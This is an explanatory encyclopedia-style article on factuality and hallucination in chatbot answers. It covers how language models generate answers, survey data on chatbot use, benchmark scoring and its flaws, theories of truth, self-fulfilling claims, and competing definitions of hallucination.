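# Factuality and hallucination in AI outputs, and their effects on social processes

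## How chatbots became a source of information

In AI research, factuality is the degree to which the claims in an AI system's output agree with the facts. A claim here is the smallest part of an output that can be true or false by itself, such as the statement that a certain museum opened in 1911. When a system presents a plausible but false or invented claim as fact, researchers and journalists usually call it a hallucination. Both terms are used most often about chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions in ordinary prose.

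Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and compute which words are likely to come next. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four years more than a billion people were using systems of this kind, many of them to look things up. Most of the difficulties with factuality arise because a technique for predicting text later came to be used as a reference work.

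### How a model produces an answer

Suppose a small-town museum closes every Tuesday, but most museums that people write about close on Mondays. A visitor asks a chatbot which day the museum is closed. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, but developers use the same steps.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text and train the model to predict each next word from the words before it. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, describe where the text comes from: developers scrape most of it from the web, that is, they copy pages automatically and in bulk, and they draw on public collections such as Common Crawl. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the text it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so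 that this quantity becomes small on average:

−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The quantity is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that comes next in the text. Training therefore rewards matching the text, and a web page with the wrong closing day affects it in the same way as a page with the right one. Models still learn many facts, because the text contains many true sentences and a model that reproduces them predicts better. But only a few pages mention the small-town museum, while many mention museums that close on Mondays. After the words "The museum closes every", the model might give Monday a probability of 0.6, Tuesday 0.3 and Sunday 0.1.

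The system turns these probabilities into text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. With the numbers above, about six visitors in ten would read that the museum closes on Mondays and three would read the correct day, Tuesday, in equally confident wording. Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, Monday rises to 78%, while Tuesday falls to 20% and Sunday to 2%. Less randomness makes the false answer more common in this case, because lowering the temperature raises the probability of the token that already ranked highest.

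A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training is the later training that turns the model into an assistant. In a common version, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Others then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Loakman and Lin describe this as aligning a model's behaviour with human preferences, and note that it usually takes a large amount of preference data. If two answers to a question about a museum give different days, a rater who has never visited it has little to go on except tone and completeness. Post-training also affects abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know", and can do so in unhelpful ways. Loakman and Lin cite research in which heavy use of methods to reduce biased and toxic output left models inclined to abstain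 on contentious topics.

In mathematics and programming, developers can use software to test whether a final number is right or a piece of code runs, then reward only the outputs that pass during training. This is better than relying on a rater's impression, but no comparable test exists for facts such as the days each museum is closed. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. This can expose a contradiction, but the model samples the reasoning token by token, just as it does the answer, and the reasoning adds no new evidence about the museum.

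Retrieval gives the model new information before it answers. The system turns the question into a search query, fetches documents from the web or a private collection, and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then predicts the answer as a continuation of both the question and the passages. If the search finds the museum's current page, the probability of "Tuesday" might rise to 0.97, but a travel guide written before the museum changed its hours could raise the probability of "Monday" just as high. "Monday" would then be faithful, meaning that it agrees with the source the model received, but false.

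Nothing in this process checks the sentence "The museum closes every Monday" against the museum's actual schedule. Pretraining compares predictions with existing text, raters judge answers by what they know and like, and retrieval supplies more text to continue from. The check happens only if somebody adds it. A developer could have software look up the day in the museum's ticketing system and block an answer that doesn't match, or the visitor could phone the museum. Training often leaves models naming a day confidently when they could abstain, and why it does so is a separate statistical question.

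### How many people ask

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave on stage (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). By late September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). That figure may include users of other products, so the growth since 2025 is approximate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, counts monthly users. On 28 October 2026, it announced that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Google's AI Mode, a form of web search that replies in prose, had passed one billion monthly users by July (IANS, *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users*, 2026).

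Adding these numbers together would overstate the number of users, because many people use more than one of the products. A monthly count also includes anyone who opened the app just once, and the totals don't separate people looking up a fact from people drafting a letter or writing code.

Surveys separate those uses. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, asked people in nine countries about their use of AI for Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). One of the researchers behind it, Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, sets out the main results. For the countries with earlier data, those results and the figures for overall use that the institute published before give this picture:

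| Weekly use of generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| For news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

News is a small part of the information people seek from chatbots. Of all respondents, 24% said they had used AI to research a topic, 20% to get advice and 18% to answer factual questions. When a chatbot gives someone a false answer about a tax deadline or a drug interaction, the exchange is private and there is no newsroom to publish a correction.

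Other surveys of news use give somewhat different levels. The Reuters Institute (2026) based its yearly study of news habits on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% used them for news weekly, up from 7% the year before, and that 1% named AI as their main source. The youngest respondents (17%) were about three times as likely as the oldest (5%) to use chatbots for news weekly. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, in which 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and 65% never did. Pew's figure may be higher partly because "at least sometimes" is a looser test than "in the past week". In both surveys, only a minority got news from chatbots, but that share grew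 by between two fifths and two thirds in a year.

Far more people come across AI-written answers without looking for them than seek them out. In the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey, 57% had seen or used an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine in the past week. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Google doesn't show its summaries for some searches about breaking news, so they matter more as a source of background facts than of breaking news.

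People use AI more for speed than for accuracy. Simon reports that 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason, and 21% chose more reliable information. Yet of those who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, so people can come to believe a tool they chose for convenience. According to Haner, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. That figure relies on users' own judgment, so it misses falsehoods they believed and probably includes some true statements they doubted.

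In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% in those markets use chatbots for news, so these figures suggest that a little under half of those users click through regularly, by their own account. Those who click through were also more likely than users of search or social media to give verification as the reason. However, a third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot itself whether a source is reliable, so they rely on the same system whose answers need checking.

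The quality of an answer depends on the model, and payment affects which models a person can use. Rijo notes that from 9 October 2026 free Gemini accounts lost access to two models and kept only Flash-Lite, while the newer Gemini 4 Argon went to paying customers. An error rate measured on a company's best model may therefore differ from the rate most of its users experience.

### Why false answers could matter beyond the person who asked

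Wrong information about a museum's opening hours can make a visitor waste a morning, but the wider worry concerns social processes, meaning activities in which people depend on one another's statements. News readers rely on a reporter's account of a council meeting, and the reporter relies on people who were there. Few voters have watched a candidate's record for themselves, so they rely on what others say about it. Patients rely on doctors, who recommend treatments based on studies that other people carried out. Much of this reliance is on shared records, which are bodies of statements, such as the research literature or case law, that many people treat as settled and build on.

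The argument that false outputs matter for such processes has four steps.

1. Models state falsehoods at some rate. Some share of the answers that people receive contains at least one false claim.
2. People accept some of these falsehoods, because they cannot recognise them or do not check.
3. Accepted falsehoods enter beliefs and records that others build on. A traveller who repeats the wrong closing day on a travel forum has created a page that the next chatbot's search may retrieve.
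4. Correction does not keep pace. New falsehoods arrive, or spread, faster than people find and remove the old ones.

Each step is an empirical claim that could prove false. The first would fail in practice if models became accurate enough, or declined to answer often enough, that false answers were rare even across billions of questions. The second depends on users, who may check exactly the answers that matter. The third would fail if most accepted falsehoods never spread beyond the original conversation and were soon forgotten. The fourth could be the opposite of what happens, since the same models can search a record for errors more cheaply than any human editor.

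A simple product shows how the steps fit together. Let N be the number of answers in a week, e the share that contain a falsehood, a the share of those that users accept, r the share of accepted falsehoods that reach a belief or record on which others build, and c the share of these that someone corrects in time. The number that remain is

N × e × a × r × (1 − c)

As an illustration, suppose chatbots give a billion answers a week and 2% contain a falsehood. Users accept half of those falsehoods, one in a thousand of the accepted ones reaches something others build on, and 90% of those are later corrected. That leaves a thousand uncorrected falsehoods each week. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.2% would reduce this to a hundred, as would raising the correction rate from 90% to 99%. Because the terms multiply, one very small share can make the total negligible, but a very large number of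 answers can keep it high even when every share is low.

The formula leaves out two things that could change the conclusion. First, it counts all falsehoods alike, although a wrong dosage in a medical guideline matters more than a thousand wrong closing days, and one false answer given to a million people may do a different kind of damage from a million separate errors. Second, it does not account for what people would have read otherwise. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use search engines less and, by a smaller margin, news sites less. Those sources also contain errors. The effect on social processes is the difference between the falsehoods people take from chatbots and the ones they would have taken from elsewhere, and that difference could in principle be positive or negative.

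## Factuality: whether what is said matches the facts

The museum in the earlier example closes on Tuesdays, so the sentence "The museum closes on Mondays" is false, however many web pages repeat it. Factuality rests on this ordinary notion of truth: a claim is true if the world is the way the claim describes it. Because most answers contain several claims, factuality comes in degrees. Split an output y into claims c₁ to cₙ, and let tᵢ be the time to which claim cᵢ refers. Then

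factuality(y) = (number of claims cᵢ that are true at tᵢ) ÷ n

The definition includes the time because the same sentence can be true one year and false the next. If the museum was closed on Mondays until 2019, a claim about its hours in 2018 has to match the old timetable.

### Counting true claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a biography of the museum's architect, Ada Brandt (invented for this example), and the reply contains ten claims. Seven are true: her birth year, birthplace, training, work on the museum, national prize, ten years of teaching and two children. The years it gives for the museum's opening and her death are false. The tenth claim is that she privately disliked the main staircase, and no letter or living witness can settle it.

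| Treatment of the staircase claim | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Count it as false | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Leave it out | 7 of 9, or 78% |
| Count it as true | 8 of 10, or 80% |

Brandt either disliked the staircase or didn't, so the factuality of the reply is either 70% or 80%, but nobody can find out which. The 78% is an estimate that leaves this claim out, which amounts to assuming that it is as likely to be true as the nine checkable claims. That is probably generous, since models make more mistakes about obscure matters. Leaving out uncheckable claims also lets a model pad its answers with them without lowering its score. Counting them as false, however, penalises true statements about people who left few documents.

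This kind of scoring became common after *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) applied it to biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked whether English Wikipedia supported them. Whole sentences were too coarse to score because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long obsolete, but the method is still in use.

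The result depends on how the annotator splits the text into claims. If Brandt's birth year and birthplace are counted as one claim instead of two, the same biography's strictest score drops from 70% to 67% (six of nine). Splitting can also lose content. "Brandt stopped teaching because the school closed" might become "Brandt stopped teaching" and "The school closed". Both could be true even if Brandt stopped for another reason. The annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore require the pieces to preserve causal, temporal and conditional relations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split preserves truth.

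An answer with a high share of true claims can also leave out important facts. The chatbot would have scored 100% if it had given only its seven true claims about Brandt, or only the birth year. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores well but ends with her exclusion from the succession, leaving out how she became queen. Their score measures precision, the share of the stated claims that are true. To measure recall, the share of the important facts that the answer includes, someone must first decide which facts are important, and they can't decide that by checking claims against the world. Weighting all claims equally raises a similar difficulty, because a wrong opening year counts as much as a false accusation of fraud.

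### Agreement with a reference

Most tests of factuality compare claims with a reference, such as Wikipedia or a key of accepted answers, rather than directly with the world. Min and colleagues explicitly counted a claim as factual if their chosen source supported it, and assumed that the source doesn't contradict itself. The parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests what models can recall without searching, likewise uses questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia.

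A reference with errors in it can misjudge a model in either direction. Let q be the share of questions for which the key is wrong. On those questions, let k be how often the model gives the key's wrong answer, and a how often it gives the true one. If the grading is otherwise sound,

measured score − true score = q × (k − a)

Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions. On those questions, a well-informed model gives the true answer 80% of the time and the key's answer 10% of the time, so its test score is seven points too low. A model that learned from the same faulty source as the key might give the key's answer 80% of the time and the true answer 10% of the time, which would make its score seven points too high. If the two models do equally well on the other questions, the worse model scores seven points higher.

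Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found correct answers marked wrong and outdated answers marked right in five well-known tests. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and looked up the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the answer keys for these questions were out of date. One test from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India was marked wrong. In more than half of the model-test pairings, over 10% of the answers to such questions were correct but marked wrong. Outdated answers were marked right when models first read the old background passages that one test supplies with its questions. For one model, answers that matched the outdated key then outnumbered factually correct answers by 12 percentage points. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers' automatic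 look-up was right only about 90% of the time.

Wikipedia also contains contradictions. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia, used an AI system to search for contradictions, and confirmed 23 by hand. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. For example, one article dates a French dukedom to 1515, while a table elsewhere dates it to 1492. In FEVEROUS, a test of automatic fact-checking, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported could have received the opposite label if the annotator had opened a different article.

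Correcting a test's questions and answer key changes scores even when the models stay the same. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised a popular test of short factual questions. The revision removed or corrected questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers and accepted a range for numbers, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4. A medical audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) flagged 125 of 612 selected questions as having a wrong, outdated or otherwise faulty reference answer. Dropping them raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. However, an AI model did the auditing, and it may make the same mistakes as the models under test. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of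 the problems. By the time of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

A low benchmark score can have several causes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent mistakes into model errors, benchmark errors (the question or answer key is defective) and grader errors (the grading program marks a right answer wrong because its form is unfamiliar). Only model errors count against a model's factuality.

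### Facts, established facts and theories of truth

Researchers often include in their definition of factuality what an output should be checked against. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as the probability that a model's output is inconsistent with "established facts". It considers only undisputed facts with a clear meaning, and disregards minor errors in reliable sources. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) similarly ties factuality to reliable sources such as dictionaries and textbooks.

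Limiting factuality to established facts makes it easier to measure but changes what it covers. In 1975, a doctor who said that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers would have contradicted the established view and been right. The number of people in the museum at this moment is a fact, though nobody has established it. The difference matters most when a model says something new, because a correct discovery matches the facts before any reference records it. It is clearer to define factuality as agreement with the facts, and to treat established facts as the best available evidence of them.

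Defining factuality as a match with the facts relies on the correspondence theory, which holds that truth is a relation to reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that to speak truly is to say of what is that it is. Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore gave the theory its modern form early in the twentieth century, holding that a belief is true when a corresponding fact exists. In a 2009 survey of 99 leading philosophy departments, 51% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the correspondence theory.

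One rival to the correspondence theory is the coherence theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) associates with British idealists such as Harold Joachim. It holds that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Pragmatists tie truth to inquiry or practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, C. S. Peirce took true beliefs to be those that people would accept at the end of inquiry, and William James defined truth by usefulness. Deflationists think all these accounts wrongly assume that truth has an underlying nature to explain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021)). For them, "It is true that the museum closes on Tuesdays" means little more than "The museum closes on Tuesdays".

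The correspondence theory of truth has its own difficulties. Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, mentions the worry that nobody could ever know that a claim corresponds to reality. Another problem is that it is hard to name the real thing that corresponds to the truth that there are no hobbits. Some philosophers answer that there are negative facts, and that this truth corresponds to one of them.

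The formula for factuality doesn't require deciding which theory of truth is right. It needs only the logician Alfred Tarski's condition that any adequate theory of truth must imply that "The museum closes on Tuesdays" is true if and only if the museum closes on Tuesdays, and likewise for every other sentence. A deflationist and a correspondence theorist would give Brandt's biography the same score. The choice of theory is more apparent in how people test factuality. Scoring against Wikipedia resembles a coherence theory with Wikipedia as the system of beliefs, although the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia mean that the system isn't fully coherent.

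### Hard cases

Adding a date can make an outdated claim true without making it useful. Asked when Russia attacked Kyiv, ChatGPT replied that no attack had happened as of its last update in September 2021. Wang and colleagues list this reply as a factual error. It is true as a claim about September 2021, and would have been false without the date, but it does not answer the question, because the attack came in February 2022.

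A vague claim can be clearly true in some cases and clearly false in others, but in borderline cases no fact settles whether it is true. *Distill and Align Decomposition* gives "Tesla is very successful" as an example of an uncheckable claim, alongside a checkable one about the company's revenue. But "very successful" would be plainly false of a company that went bankrupt in its first month. Numerical answers can be borderline too. Haas and colleagues describe a question about how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify, with 200 as the expected answer. A model replied that three a minute makes 180, and the automatic grader failed to settle on a verdict. Whoever writes the answer key has to decide how far an answer can be from the expected number and still count as correct.

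People may disagree about a claim because the evidence is thin or because they mean different things by it. If historians disagree about whether Brandt or a business partner drew the museum's plans, one side is right and the formula applies, though nobody can compute the score. If they disagree about whether an extension counts as a new building, someone must define "new building" before the formula can apply. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) puts ambiguous examples from fact-checking tests into a separate collection. This makes scores on the remaining examples more reliable, but those scores are little guide to performance on the contested questions where people may most want help.

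Evaluative claims often become factual once the answer includes who made the judgment. PerplexityAI stated that Chadwick Boseman's achievements would surely prove heroic, without saying that this was a critic's judgment from a tribute in *The Guardian*. An encyclopedia could confirm that the critic wrote this, but not that the achievements were heroic. Of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues examined, five were subjective in this way. Moral claims are harder to assess because philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. A tester can leave moral claims out of n and report how many there were.

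A statement about an existing work of fiction can be true or false, even if it describes a character who never existed. For example, SimpleQA Verified contains a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in a certain department. The answer "In the series, he worked there for seven years" is a claim about a real series. When a user asks for a new story, the model isn't describing the world, so the story's sentences don't count as claims.

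Finally, an answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate's record and it replies that the candidate "was never convicted of fraud". If nobody ever accused the candidate of fraud, the reply is true but wrongly suggests that someone did. As *SoK* explains, readers infer more than the words support, and splitting an answer into claims may preserve the truth of the words but lose what they imply. The gap between what a sentence says and what it implies is smaller for arithmetic. VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 false claims in a test where other methods accepted between 6 and 92. To catch the misleading reply about the candidate, a checker would have to add the implied claim to the list, and readers may disagree about what a sentence implies.

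### Claims that belief can make true

Unlike the museum's closing day, some social facts change when people's beliefs about them change. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton told the story of a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton called a false account of a situation a self-fulfilling prophecy when it leads people to act in ways that make it true.

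A false claim that a bank is insolvent can become true if enough depositors act on it. For example, a bank that has $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans, and owes depositors $90 million, is solvent because its assets exceed its debts by $10 million. But if it has to sell loans in a hurry, buyers pay only half their value. If depositors withdraw $30 million, the bank pays out its $20 million in cash and sells loans worth $20 million to raise the other $10 million. It then has $60 million in loans and owes depositors $60 million, so any further withdrawal makes it insolvent. The false claim therefore becomes true if it leads depositors to withdraw more than a third of their money.

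Depositors may withdraw their money after a chatbot falsely tells them that their bank is failing, even if they don't believe it, because a depositor who knows that the bank is sound still has a reason to withdraw if other people seem likely to. Deposit insurance weakens that reason, and a denial from the bank or its regulator may stop a run, so the false answer would often have no such effect. A chatbot that gives the same false answer to a million people might move a third of the deposits, which a clerk who misinforms ten customers can't do.

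The formula can handle such a claim if it is about the present. "The bank is insolvent", written at nine in the morning, is false if the bank was solvent at nine, even if it collapsed at three. But a fact-checker who consults the evening news will find an insolvent bank and may mark the morning's claim as true, relying on evidence that the claim helped to produce. A fair check needs the bank's accounts from before the rumour.

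Factuality is harder to apply to forecasts that can affect their own outcome. If a chatbot tells enough depositors that their bank will fail this week, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast that the bank will survive the week could be just as accurate if it keeps them calm. Either forecast might come true, so factuality gives a developer no reason to prefer one. The developer needs another standard, such as what would have happened if the chatbot had declined to answer, or how much harm each outcome does.

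A false claim that a candidate is ahead can also become true because people believe it. Suppose 480 of 1,000 voters support one candidate and 520 support the other, and a chatbot wrongly tells them that the first is ahead. If 21 of the 520 switch because they want to back the winner, the first candidate leads by 501 to 499. But the claim could also cost the first candidate votes if supporters relax and stay at home. A true statement can become false in a similar way. If a chatbot tells enough visitors that a museum is quiet on Thursday mornings, the museum may stop being quiet then.

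In these cases belief changes the facts by changing what people do, while in others the belief is part of the fact. "Most residents trust the mayor" is true because of what residents think, and hearing it may lead a few more of them to agree. Neither kind of case refutes the correspondence theory. Kirkham (1998), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, points out that truth can consist in correspondence with facts even if the facts depend on minds. But such statements can change what they describe, so one has to know both whether a statement matched the facts and whether it did so before people acted on it.

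### The argument that language models are not factual

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, EMNLP 2023) sets out a proof that language models "are not factual". The argument starts from the fact that models learn from text and never observe what it refers to.

Let R(x) be the state of the world that sentence x describes. Let V₀ assign 1 to every state that actually obtains and 0 to every other. Sentence x is then true if V₀[R(x)] = 1, and a model is factual, in Bouyamourn's sense, only if every sentence it produces is true. The model, in simplified form, picks the sentence ŷ that is most probable given its training text C and the prompt P:

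ŷ = argmax f(x | C, P)

V₀ doesn't appear in this expression. Two worlds could contain exactly the same training text even if the museum closes on Mondays in one and on Tuesdays in the other. The model would have the same input in both, so it would give the same answer, which would be false in at least one of them. The most probable sentence therefore isn't necessarily true. A second theorem extends this result to training text that contains no falsehoods. Models produce sentences that aren't in the text, and a new sentence can resemble true ones without meaning the same as any of them.

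The proof is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than the phrase "not factual" suggests. One false sentence in a billion makes a model non-factual by this definition, and Bouyamourn grants that the result doesn't mean that models always hallucinate. The result also doesn't show how often they are right. The proof changes the world while holding the text fixed. In practice the two tend to change together, because museum staff update the website when the hours change. Suppose 95 of 100 museum websites give the right closing day and a model repeats them. Then 95 of the model's 100 answers are true, even though, given the text, they don't depend on the world.

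The argument also applies to people. A historian who knows about a battle only from documents would write the same account if the battle had gone differently but the documents were the same. If this shows that the model isn't factual, then the historian isn't either. Both lack a guarantee that their account is true, as does anyone whose evidence falls short of proof.

A model's sentences can be true or false even if the model never learns what they refer to. "The museum closes on Mondays" has its meaning in English, whoever or whatever wrote it, and a visitor who goes on a Monday can find out whether it is true. This is consistent with Bouyamourn's own definitions, in which R belongs to the language, not the model.

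The argument is right that predicting text does not include checking it against the world. As a remedy, Bouyamourn proposes a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. The system collects evidence, generates candidate answers with the model, and prints only those that paraphrase something in the evidence. If none do, it replies "I don't know."

This makes the output faithful to the evidence, but true only if the evidence is true. If the evidence is Wikipedia, the system could date the French dukedom to 1515 for one user and 1492 for another, and be faithful to its source both times. The output also can't go beyond the evidence, and Bouyamourn acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence in some fields.

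## What counts as a hallucination

When a chatbot repeats a museum's old closing day from an outdated travel guide, its answer is faithful to the source but false. Whether it is a hallucination depends on the definition. Researchers who built programs for summarising and translating used the word for content that the source didn't support, so this answer wouldn't count. Most people who talk about chatbots would call it a hallucination, because they use the word for a falsehood presented as fact.

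### From image processing to chatbots

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it in a favourable sense. A program that sharpens a small, blurred image has to add detail that the original lacks, and its developers want it to. Vision researchers later used the word for a fault, such as a caption that mentions an object that isn't in the picture.

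Researchers working on text adopted the word for a similar fault. Ji and colleagues give the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The programs they discuss mostly worked from a source, such as an article to summarise or a table of basketball scores to write up, so an evaluator could check the output against the source without considering whether either was true. Ji and colleagues even count it as a hallucination when a model reproduces a real person's email address from its training text, because the address doesn't appear in the input.

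Chatbot users often supply no source for the answer to contradict. If someone asks who the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal was, and the model names the wrong queen, the answer is wrong but doesn't conflict with the question. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a wider definition of hallucination, which covers output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established knowledge. A summary that renames a friend called Hill as Lucas, for example, conflicts with the user's input. The paper reports that recent research concentrates on conflicts with established knowledge.

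Zhang and colleagues also count every claim that nobody can verify as a hallucination. By that rule, the statement that the architect Ada Brandt privately disliked her staircase is a hallucination even if it is true. They chose the rule because it is easy to apply, and they acknowledge that others disagree. An idea for a research paper, for example, can be unverifiable and still useful.

### Truth and faithfulness

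*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides unsupported content into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the source, while an extrinsic one adds information that the source doesn't contain. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a news article reporting that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, that is an extrinsic hallucination because the article neither confirms nor denies it, though it may be true.

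Maynez and colleagues checked how often such additions are true by asking trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. More than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, but the true additions still matter for the definition. For example, one article about a London mayoral election didn't mention the year. A model correctly added "2016", as had the journalist who wrote the original summary. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are factual and improve the summary.

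An output is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world. It can be either one without the other. The examples in the table assume that the museum actually closes on Tuesdays.

| | Faithful to the source | Unfaithful to the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **True** | The museum's website gives Tuesday, and the chatbot answers "Tuesday". | An outdated guide gives Monday, but the chatbot answers "Tuesday". |
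| **False** | An outdated guide gives Monday, and the chatbot answers "Monday". | The museum's website gives Tuesday, but the chatbot answers "Monday". |

The older definition of hallucination covers all answers that are unfaithful to the source text, while the usual definition for chatbots covers all false answers. Suppose that of a system's 100 answers, 80 are true and faithful, 4 are true but unfaithful, 10 are false but faithful, and 6 are false and unfaithful. Its hallucination rate is 10% by the older definition and 16% by the newer one.

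The difference also affects what a developer should fix. Making this system perfectly faithful would reduce the older rate to zero, but the number of false answers would fall only from 16 to 14. The six answers that had departed from a good source would become true, but the four that had departed from a bad source would become false, and the ten that repeat a bad source would stay false.

Researchers don't use the labels consistently either. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Maynez and colleagues count a true addition such as "2016" as extrinsic, but under Cossio's definition it probably isn't a hallucination. Two papers that report rates of extrinsic hallucination may therefore be measuring different things.

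### A classification based on logic

van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, objects that the existing definitions lump together errors that carry different risks. The proposed remedy is to ask two questions about logical consequence: does the output follow from the input, and does the input follow from the output? Suppose a database describes a place as a restaurant that serves Italian food at low prices.

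| Output | Does it follow from the input? | Does the input follow from it? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An affordable Italian restaurant | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
| An Italian restaurant | Yes | No | Too weak |
| An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | No | Yes | Too strong |
| A vegetarian restaurant | No | No | Logically independent |
| An affordable Norwegian restaurant | No | No | Contradictory |

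Ji and colleagues would call both vegetarian examples extrinsic hallucinations, although "a vegetarian restaurant" also leaves out the cuisine and the price. An earlier scheme by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner does record omissions, but it gives "a vegetarian restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" the same label, though only the second contradicts the database. Van Deemter's scheme separates all of these and has categories for self-contradictory outputs ("a veggie steak restaurant") and empty ones ("Italian or not").

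For programs that must express everything in a given input, this scheme puts every possible output in exactly one category, as long as the input is consistent. However, it does not distinguish large mismatches from small ones, so "The cat is on the mat" is in the same category as "a vegetarian restaurant". Summaries need a looser version of the scheme, because a good summary leaves things out.

The scheme mostly fails for a chatbot that answers open questions, because there is no input that the answer is meant to express. Treating everything that shaped the answer, including the training text, as the input doesn't solve the problem. Van Deemter points out that such an input would tend to contain contradictions, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Every answer would then count as supported, including both "The museum closes on Mondays" and "The museum never closes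 on Mondays". The remaining test is whether the answer is true, which van Deemter considers hard to settle objectively for something like a political essay.

### Errors, lies, confabulation and bullshit

Someone might falsely say "The museum closes on Mondays" for several reasons. A receptionist who misreads the timetable makes an ordinary error. A receptionist who knows the museum closes on Tuesdays but says Mondays to mislead a visitor is lying. A retired curator with memory loss may sincerely fill the gap with a plausible day, which psychologists call confabulation. A tour guide who doesn't know but names a day to sound well informed is bullshitting, in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in a 1986 essay. Someone who hallucinates in the medical sense sees a "Closed" sign that isn't there.

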